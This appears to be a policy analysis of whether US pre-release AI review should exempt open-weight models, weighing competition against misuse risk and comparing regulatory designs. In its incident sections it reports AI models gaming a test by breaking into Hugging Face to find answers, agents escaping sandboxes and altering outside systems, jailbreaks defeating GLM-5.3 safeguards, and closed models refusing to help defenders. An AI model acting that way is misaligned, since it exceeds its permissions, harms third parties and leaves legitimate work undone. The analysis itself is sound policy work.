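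The signatories want policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". They argue that open weights lower costs, create competition among developers, chip makers and cloud companies, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They admit that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models, that outsiders can find flaws in open models, and that a few closed models would become single points of failure.

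Amodei agrees with much of the argument about competition but doubts that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence such as a vaccine would take years to deliver. Neither the letter nor his post includes measurements on this point. The balance may be different in software, because a company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day.

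Most of the signatories have a clear interest in open models. They include chip makers, open-weight developers, hosts, and customers such as DoorDash and Coinbase that save money by using open models. Google and OpenAI are exceptions, since they earn far more from closed models. But signing committed them to little, because the letter does not ask for any particular exemption, and a company can oppose "premature" restrictions while supporting a test it considers timely.

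OpenAI appears to hold roughly that position. A spokesperson told Axios that advances in Chinese open models "are not an argument against openness" but do show the need for a national framework. The framework would let the United States evaluate new models quickly, manage their risks and get the strongest tools to people who defend computer systems. But according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, OpenAI has not explained how open models would fit in, so it is unclear whether the company would keep the exemption. OpenAI would gain from closer scrutiny of open rivals.

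### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of using fear of AI to obtain strict rules that Anthropic can easily meet but smaller or open-model developers cannot. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) describes their argument on X in August. Sacks compared an AI regulator to the DMV, the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted long waits for approval and a handicap against China, which he said would not adopt the same constraints. He wrote that Amodei believes frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks's side believes it is "too powerful to centralize".

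Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to cutting-edge models. This is a good answer for small start-ups but a weaker one for a strong challenger, which would lose an exemption based on capability just as its model became good enough to take customers from Anthropic.

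Kahn also replies to Sacks that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, even if large chains find it easier to comply. The comparison is loose, because opening a restaurant costs a tiny fraction of what it takes to train a frontier model, and losing one competitor matters more in a market with only four or five serious ones. Kahn is more convincing on China, which already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. Two Chinese developers have also limited their open releases this year without any American rule requiring it.

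Sacks's point about centralisation is harder to dismiss. If a few companies control the strongest models, their mistakes and political power are dangers too, and a safety review that weakened their competitors would increase those dangers. Amodei accepts that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but argues that open models are only a partial remedy because training and running them still takes a lot of computing power. Sacks has interests of his own, since he has spent much of his career investing in technology companies, many of which would benefit from light rules.

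### Weights that nobody can recall

The best argument against the exemption is that a developer cannot undo an open release, so testing beforehand should matter more for open models than for closed ones. Suppose a developer misses a dangerous ability in its model, and people who misuse it cause $10 million of harm a month. If the model is closed and the developer fixes the problem after a month, the harm is $10 million. If the model is open, the misuse continues. If another company then publishes an equally dangerous model five months after the first, the misuse would have happened from that point anyway, so the first release is responsible for $50 million of harm.

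Let h be the harm per month, d the number of months a closed developer needs to fix the problem, and g the number of months until people could download an equally dangerous model from someone else. A test before release could prevent at most

- h × d for a closed model;
- h × g for an open model.

The test matters more for the open model whenever g is larger than d. Amodei's argument therefore holds for an open model that is well ahead of all the others. If people can already download one just as dangerous, g is zero and the test prevents nothing, however permanent the release. (The sum assumes that the test finds the problem, that the developer acts on it and that h is the same in both cases. In practice h is probably higher for an open model, because users can strip out its safeguards.)

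Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher with no obvious commercial stake, makes a different case for the exemption in the Washington Examiner article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026). He argues that review suits a closed model because its developer controls the model, its safeguards and who gets access. But people soon change an open model or connect it to new tools, he says, so a federal test could be out of date within days and still give users a false sense of security. He would rather test the systems people actually run, especially those with access to live networks and passwords.

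Testers can partly address this problem by first training the model to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This gives a rough upper limit on what a modified version could do at the time, but not on what people might achieve later with better tools. Such a test is harder and more expensive than an ordinary one, which is a fair objection to a 30-day limit. But the ease of modifying a model is also one reason to worry about it.

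Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 gives some idea of what a short check of an open model achieves. On 14 August the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During that time it would strengthen safeguards and give selected security partners access (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to stay registered for as long as they use the models most capable of hacking (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*).

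The delay gave defenders some time but did not produce strong safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, but never succeeded against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's researchers also used GLM-5.3 for simulated attacks, and it never refused. According to Forkast, the British and American evaluators found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations either.

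An American review of an open model might therefore do more good by giving defenders a few weeks' notice than by improving the model. The US government already tests prominent open models after their release. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, including its safeguards, and published an assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights were due. Defenders could still use the results as a warning, but it was too late for them to affect the release.

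### Count only the added risk

Defenders of open models reply that a regulator should count only the danger a release adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, other open models and ordinary tools such as web search. ComplexDiscovery traces this idea, known as marginal risk, to a policy brief that Rishi Bommasani and others published at Stanford in December 2023. They argued that the evidence of added danger was limited compared with the alarm about it. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration likewise recommended monitoring the evidence before restricting open weights.

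The principle is sound, and g measures it in the sum above. But the evidence behind those early conclusions concerned much weaker models. Regulators also have to compare a new release with what attackers can actually get. Anthropic had already shown that its Mythos Preview could turn published security fixes into working attacks, but criminals could not sign up for it. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. When an open model gains a similar ability, far more people have access to that ability, even though it is not new.

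Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good illustration of added risk. The company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would not push the limits of what freely available models can do, as Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports. Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws gave these results:

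| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, also open | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but lost only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. On this test, the released model added nothing to what people could already do with DeepSeek's, while the uncut one would have scored higher than any earlier open model. But on AISI's simulated networks, the released K3.1 Pro was the first open model to match Mythos 5. AISI's result deserves more weight, because Moonshot chose its own test and was under pressure from Washington at the time. By AISI's measure, the release gave attackers a more capable model than any they could already download.

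K3's low score may be partly due to closed labs' safeguards. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 partly on answers from Claude. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so K3 would have learned little about attacks from those answers. If so, the protection was brief, since K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many tasks three months later.

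A series of small increases can also pass a test of added risk. Suppose a regulator ignores any release that raises what attackers can do by 5% or less over the best open model so far. Fifteen releases that each add 5% would about double what attackers can do, yet each developer could truthfully say it had added very little. A regulator can avoid this by measuring from a fixed date, but then the last developer in the series is held responsible for increases that mostly came from others.

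### What attackers do with open models

Epoch AI has provided the clearest demonstration of what an open model can do. In October, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, reported that GLM-5.3 could compromise six recent versions of the Firefox browser by using security fixes that Firefox's maker had published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, after more than $100,000 of preparation and experiments. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

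Their result weakens one argument for the exemption. Closed models are usually months ahead of open ones in hacking, so defenders who can use them have time to find old flaws before attackers can download an equally capable model. That lead doesn't help with flaws that have just become public. Users are then safe only if the repair reaches them before an attacker can exploit the flaw, so Ament and colleagues urge software makers to deliver repairs faster.

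Other tests suggest that the best open models are dangerous but not yet reliable. In AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, but it was still behind the leading models.

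In June, hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them, a security consultant told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has the most direct evidence of actual misuse. On 24 November, its post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. According to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the agency thinks ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks. David Chismon, who co-wrote the post, had recently warned that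 AI would probably help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, which is closer to Amodei's view than to the letter's.

The rise began soon after Z.ai was due to publish GLM-5.3, but the timing proves little. The agency mentions open models and resellers together, and resellers often give access to closed models, so this report does not show how many attacks depended on open weights. The overall damage is also unclear. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that, at the start of November, officials had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws that AI was uncovering.

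The open models named in this evidence are all Chinese, so the American framework would not cover them with or without the exemption. The evidence shows what an American open model might do if it became equally capable, but the exemption has caused none of the harm so far.

### Closed models broke into other companies' systems

The most serious known breach by AI models in 2026, the July attack on Hugging Face, involved closed models. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual refusals to test their hacking ability, and the models broke in to look for the test's answers. According to ComplexDiscovery, the leading American closed models refused to process evidence from the attack because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face used an open Chinese model instead to help contain the attack.

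Anthropic, like OpenAI, disclosed cases in which agents escaped from test environments and hacked outside systems (*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026)). Britain's AISI reported unauthorised actions by agents running on both companies' models, according to Oktenli. An open model, Kimi K3, also got onto the internet from a test environment in Britain because of a configuration error, though it did no direct harm (OECD, *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026)).

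These incidents support the letter's claim that closed models are not safe merely because they are closed. Hugging Face's experience also supports the claim that defenders sometimes need an open model. But the incidents do not justify exempting open models from a test, since open-weight developers can have the same accidents before release.

Control over the weights did matter afterwards. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, restricted its test environments and monitored its models more closely. Some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. An open-weight developer could take the same steps but could not impose them on anyone else running its model.

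### When the trade is worth making

The exemption is a good trade if it gives customers better or cheaper models sooner and adds little to what attackers can already download. For an American open model, that depends on how capable the model is compared with the review threshold and with other open models:

| Hacking ability of the American open model | What the exemption does for competition | What it adds to the danger |
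|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | Nothing, since there would be no review | Nothing |
| Above the threshold, but people can already download an equally capable model | Brings the release forward by up to 30 days | Probably little |
| Above the threshold and ahead of every other open model | Brings the release forward by up to 30 days | Possibly a great deal, with no way to undo it |

No American open model seems to be above the threshold yet. If one reaches Mythos 5's level in early 2027, as recent lags suggest, Kimi K3.1 Pro will have been at that level for several months. The exemption would then save the American developer some time at little extra risk, at least in hacking. The added risk would outweigh the time saved if an American developer overtook the Chinese ones, as the policy's supporters hope will happen.

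A rough calculation shows how large the risk would have to be to justify a review. A company that moved a trillion tokens of work a year from closed to open models would save about $570,000 at the average prices in Menlo's survey. Suppose a new open model led 1,000 such companies to switch, and a review delayed it by 30 days. Together they would lose about

1,000 × $570,000 × 30 / 365 ≈ $47 million

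If the review might prevent an attack causing $5 billion of damage, it would be worth the delay if it had a more than roughly 1% chance of doing so. For an attack causing $500 million of damage, the chance would have to be above 9%. The number of companies and the damage figures are invented, and the $47 million is probably too high even under the calculation's assumptions, because many of the companies could use an older open model while they waited. The calculation also leaves out the staff costs of the review and any lasting benefit from a less concentrated industry.

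Nobody knows the chance. It depends on how often testers would find a danger that the developer had missed, and on what the developer would do about it. Under a voluntary framework, a company could learn that its model was dangerous and publish it anyway. GLM-5.3's two-week delay is a single case from a company that tested its own model, so it is weak evidence of what government testers would achieve.

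Evidence on biological weapons is thinner still. Amodei's most alarming example comes from biology, but the studies of misuse described above are all about hacking, as is the threshold in Trump's order. A model could add nothing to the danger in one field and a lot in the other, so even if a future American open model were no better at hacking than Kimi K3.1 Pro, its abilities in biology would still have to be tested to know whether it was safe to publish.

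## Choose a rule by comparing designs

An exemption for open models is one way to spare challengers the burden of review. A government could instead review only the most capable models, exempt small companies, review everyone's models by a strict deadline, or offer the leading labs something they want in return for publishing weights. The best choice depends on which challengers the government wants to help. A Chinese developer can refuse to take part under any of these designs, so the government would need separate measures to reach Chinese models.

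### Four developers under five designs

Suppose four developers each finish a model that is good enough at hacking to need review:

- a large American lab with a closed model and $40 billion in annual revenue;
- a large American cloud company that publishes its weights;
- an American start-up with a closed model, $40 million in annual revenue and $300 million a year in research spending;
- a Chinese company that publishes its weights and does not cooperate with American officials.

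A review takes one month, or three if the agency has a backlog. Only equal review has a deadline after which a developer may release its model anyway. The table gives the delay in months.

| Design | Large closed lab | American cloud company (open) | American start-up (closed) | Chinese company (open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket exemption for open models | Covered, 1–3 | Exempt, 0 | Covered, 1–3 | Out of reach, 0 |
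| Review above a capability level | Covered, 1–3 | Covered, 1–3 | Covered, 1–3 | Out of reach, 0 |
| Exemption by size or revenue | Covered, 1–3 | Covered, 1–3 | Exempt, 0 | Out of reach, 0 |
| Equal review with a deadline and published criteria | Covered, at most 1 | Covered, at most 1 | Covered, at most 1 | Out of reach, 0 |
| Open releases in exchange for antitrust protection | If it joins, 0 for its flagship and 1–3 for its open version | 0, or 1–3 if it joins | 0 if it stays out | Out of reach, 0 |

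The blanket exemption spares the cloud company, which can easily afford a review, and delays the start-up, which may not be able to afford one. An exemption by size spares the start-up and delays the cloud company. Any design that requires the cloud company to undergo review also gives its Chinese rival a relative advantage. At release, Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind the closed models and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, a difference of 111 days. A 30-day review of Ergo alone would have widened the gap between them to 141 days.

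Three months is a long time in this industry. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model "very substantial".

### A blanket exemption relies on a promise to publish

The blanket exemption is the easiest design to run, because officials only have to check whether the public can get the weights. It also does little harm to safety if reviewing an open model would achieve nothing. Tech Brew suggests that this was one reason for the American exemption, since users can remove any safeguards officials have tested.

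Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that every model should get the same review. He compares two versions of Meta's Muse Spark. During a security test, the closed version 1.1 got onto the internet through a configuration error and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, which would have exempted it from the review. It is hard to see why one version should be reviewed and the other exempt when they are so similar. MacCarthy also argues that people can remove safeguards from closed models, but this is less convincing because a closed developer can detect the attempt and cut off the account.

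A developer could most easily abuse the exemption by claiming it first and publishing the weights much later. Moonshot's twelve days of exclusive sales did little harm, but a developer that sold a model for six months before publishing it would get most of the benefits of a closed model without the review. Officials can detect this by recording when each exempt model's weights appear, and under what licence. They could also withdraw the exemption from any developer that takes more than, say, 30 days to publish the weights.

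### Amodei's outline sets the line by capability

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier in general. Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) adds that a government agency, or testers it licenses, would check frontier models for dangers in biology, hacking and loss of control, and that the government could stop a training run as well as a release. Parekh calls this "something close to a license to train".

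Amodei would pace the frontier by blocking any model that reached a certain level of ability without matching safeguards. He had also considered limiting the computing power that labs use for research, but now prefers a test of ability because it rewards developers for making models safer. Such a test would leave weaker models alone, whoever develops them. A challenger that reached the frontier would be treated much less generously than under the American exemption, because publishing its model's weights would not spare it a review.

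Under the speed limit, a lab waits 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for its own AI research, but it can sell the model in the meantime. Anthropic is introducing a 14-day version for itself, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested both waits in a forecasting model of how AI might speed up its own development. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and the 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Neither wait stops research, because the lab keeps working with its previous model, which is only slightly worse.

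Gould and Bostock point out that 126 days is far less than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes pacing could provide. But a wait of that length could matter a great deal to competition. If it applied only to American labs, an independent rival abroad could in principle close the whole four-month gap by the end of the modelled period. A rival that learns from the labs' models would gain less, and the forecast is speculative.

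Capability thresholds tend to go out of date as models improve. If officials don't raise the threshold, they end up reviewing challengers whose models are no more dangerous than ones people can already download. Officials can spot this by checking whether a growing number of reviewed models score below the best open model on the same hacking test.

### The FRONTIER Act sets it by size

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from July, has no exemption for open models. Its duties depend on computing power and size, with revenue and spending counted over the previous three years:

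| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A public report with each new model, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A published safety framework, a yearly outside audit, registration and a fee |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending | A licensed outside verifier, which reports at least every six months |

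The example start-up would be in the lowest tier if its model used enough computing power, because it spends $900 million over three years. The bill does not require a review before release, so even the largest developers would face no routine delay. The 1–3 months in the table apply if a government adds a review to an exemption of this kind.

A developer cannot avoid the duties by selling a model first and publishing it later. The bill lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", which requires a new public report if the change calls for a fresh risk assessment.

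The bill also lets the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90, so a suspension could run for 135 days before the secretary had to justify renewing it.

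An order would apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. An independent host that had already downloaded the weights could probably keep offering the model. The power is therefore useful against an open-weight developer mainly before the weights are published.

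Federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders, though they could still use other laws for other reasons. The Institute for Law & AI objects to the use of powers that were not designed for frontier AI and to the lack of due process for the company. The bill would address much of that objection, and OpenAI and Anthropic would probably benefit most, since the government has acted mainly against them. Nolan reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, argues that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency". The present framework gives the NSA a central role.

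The bill would override state laws on the same subjects. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples. A single set of rules is cheaper to follow, which helps small firms most. But a company with $100 million in annual revenue and $400 million in annual AI spending would count as large under the bill but not under California's law. According to Parekh, Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed.

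The bill allows officials to raise the computing threshold but not to lower it, which is a serious flaw. As training becomes more efficient, more frontier models will fall below 10²⁶ operations, and Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

Anthropic's own June framework has a lower threshold. According to Quartz (2026), it covers models above 10²⁵ operations from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending, and would let the government block or delay a release. If the start-up raised its research spending to $1.5 billion a year, it would come under Anthropic's framework despite its tiny revenue. The FRONTIER Act would move it only to the middle tier, where it would need an audit but no review before release.

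Any size test gives companies a reason to stay just below the limit. For example, a large company might take a minority stake in a lab so that regulators do not count the two together. If several developers report revenue or spending slightly under a threshold, they are probably staying below it deliberately. A more serious warning sign would be an exempt company's model coming first on a hacking test.

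LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. Democrats will then control both houses, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a broader AI bill.

### Equal review needs an agency that can keep up

Published criteria and a fixed deadline both help small developers without exempting anyone. With a deadline, a start-up can plan its launch and tell its investors when revenue should begin.

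OpenAI has proposed a deadline of this kind. Its framework would let a developer release a model if the government's evaluator misses the deadline, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains. The institute argues that most of what the framework depends on, including measurement methods and testing organisations, does not yet exist.

Suppose an agency can test three models a month and developers submit five. Without a deadline, the queue grows by two models a month, and after six months it holds twelve models, or four months' work. With a one-month deadline there is no queue, but developers release two of every five models untested, so the deadline reduces delay at the expense of safety. The share of models released without a completed test would measure the size of the safety problem.

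A developer can withdraw an untested closed model from the market but cannot recall published weights. The law could therefore let an open-weight developer sell API access when the deadline passed but require it to withhold the weights until the test was finished. The developer would earn some money in the meantime, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but hosts and customers who wanted to run the model themselves would have to wait.

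The reviewer could also be an industry body. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises financial markets. The White House was reviewing the plan in July, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

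The template is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees securities brokers. FINRA is legally a nonprofit corporation, but the SEC can approve, change or veto its rules, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) explains. Fortune (2026) reports that the SEC is also the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such bodies. This may explain why a financial regulator would supervise AI model testing.

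Lawfare traces the idea from an article in April to a Google proposal in June and an essay in July by Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind. Under Google's proposal, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised Hassabis's industry-funded plan.

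Support from so many incumbents is a reason to look closely at who would run the body and how it would raise money. Suppose it costs $200 million a year and has five members: four labs with $40 billion each in annual revenue and the start-up with $40 million. If they split the cost equally, each pays $40 million, which is all of the start-up's revenue. If they pay in proportion to revenue, the start-up owes about $50,000.

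Who controls the rules matters even more. The original Lawfare proposal would build on existing cooperation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes every major frontier lab except xAI. The Cato Institute warns that if federal law made membership or certification a condition of release, expelling a lab or refusing to certify its model could shut the lab out of the market. The lab's competitors might influence that decision. If newcomers waited longer for certification or failed more often than established members with similar models, that would be good evidence that the incumbents had captured the certifying body.

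### Antitrust protection in exchange for open weights

The leading labs want Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats such as theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes that, in exchange, any lab using this protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

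The institute argues that many developers choose Chinese models because American open releases are irregular and therefore hard to plan around. A release schedule would solve that problem. Hosts and customers would gain most, since competition among hosts would also lower the price of the new American models.

The bargain would have mixed effects on challengers. Amazon, Nvidia and smaller open-weight developers would have to compete with free models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Chinese developers would face the same competition and might also find distillation harder. The start-up with the closed model would lose customers to the free models and gain little from the antitrust protection. The bargain would probably do more for competition between American and Chinese models than for competition within the United States.

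How much anyone gains depends on how old the labs' models are when they publish them. If open models lag as far behind as the latest releases did, a closed model published 12 months after launch would arrive about 300 days after a Chinese open model had matched it, and 190 days after Ergo's successors had. A closed model published after three months would arrive 85 days before the American open models caught up, and only 26 days after the best Chinese one did.

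A lab would prefer to keep the protection and publish something old or weak. Officials could detect this by comparing each scheduled release with the best open model available that day. The labs might also use their right to cooperate for more than security, for instance by agreeing on terms that keep all their competitors from using their models. If several labs adopted nearly identical restrictions at the same time, officials would have a reason to investigate.

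### Where American rules can reach Chinese models

Moonshot and DeepSeek could decline a purely voluntary review, though a mandatory one might legally apply to them. The FRONTIER Act applies to developers operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", which could include a Chinese company that sells API access to Americans. But it would be difficult to collect a fine from a company with few assets in the United States, and the company could stop selling access there while Americans kept downloading its weights.

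Export controls are poorly suited to this problem. The June order against Anthropic worked because the company controlled access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and could switch them off. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that once a developer has published weights, such controls work only at the right chokepoints. They also restrict what leaves the United States, whereas Moonshot's weights come in from China.

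Chips are one such chokepoint. If Chinese developers can buy fewer advanced chips, they have less computing power to train new models and serve customers. This could slow foreign challengers for years, but it does nothing about weights that are already public. It would also raise costs for challengers whose models carry no particular danger, so it is a poorly targeted way to enforce a safety review.

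Hosts are a more direct target. MacCarthy would require every model offered in the US market to comply with American safety rules, and notes that the law can reach Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who objects that a ban would stop only legitimate American users, while "bad actors abroad would simply download them". MacCarthy replies that pushing a dangerous model underground would make it harder to find and less attractive to ordinary companies.

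Both are partly right. A rule for hosts would do little against skilled attackers, who need only one copy. But it would make competition much more equal, because many businesses get open models through a host. It also would not need the developer's cooperation, since officials can download and test an open model themselves, as CAISI already does. American hosts could offer the model once it had passed. If the test took a month, the Chinese company in the table would face a one-month delay in the US hosting market, the same delay as an American rival under equal review with a deadline.

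The rule would be hardest on companies such as DoorDash that have already built a Chinese model into a larger system. A sudden ban could do them more damage than a delay before hosts offered a new model. Companies that run the weights on their own servers would not be affected unless the rule covered them too. That might give companies that use hosts a reason to switch to private servers, which would be an early sign that the rule was failing.

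Government purchasing rules have a narrower reach. The House chairs want limits on Chinese models in federal contract work, which could move some business to American open models but would leave most private customers free to choose. The limits would be a fairly cheap way to create demand for an American challenger, but if agencies bought closed models instead, they would mostly help incumbents.

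MacCarthy also argues that if the United States exempts Chinese open models from review, it gives up something it could offer China in return for cooperation on AI safety. That offer matters less to Chinese developers who earn very little from American customers, so they have less reason to agree.

### A combination that follows the best open model

Officials could combine the designs. They could review a model only if it was better at hacking, or at helping to make biological weapons, than any model the public could already download. They could publish that test, set a one-month deadline and charge fees in proportion to revenue. American hosts would have to wait for the same test before offering a stronger Chinese model.

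In the example, suppose the Chinese company's new model is the best open one, ahead of the cloud company's and the start-up's but behind the closed lab's. Once people can download it, the cloud company and the start-up need no review, and the closed lab waits up to a month. This would help both kinds of challenger without requiring them to publish their weights. It would also avoid testing American models for dangers that testing could no longer prevent because the Chinese model is already public.

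The drawback is that the least careful developer would set the threshold. Each time someone published a more dangerous model, American labs could release closed models up to the same level of danger without review. This is reasonable for misuse, because attackers could use the published model anyway. That reasoning doesn't extend to accidents like OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, where the danger came from how particular models behaved inside their developer's own tests. Rules to prevent such accidents would have to apply during development, regardless of which models people could already download.
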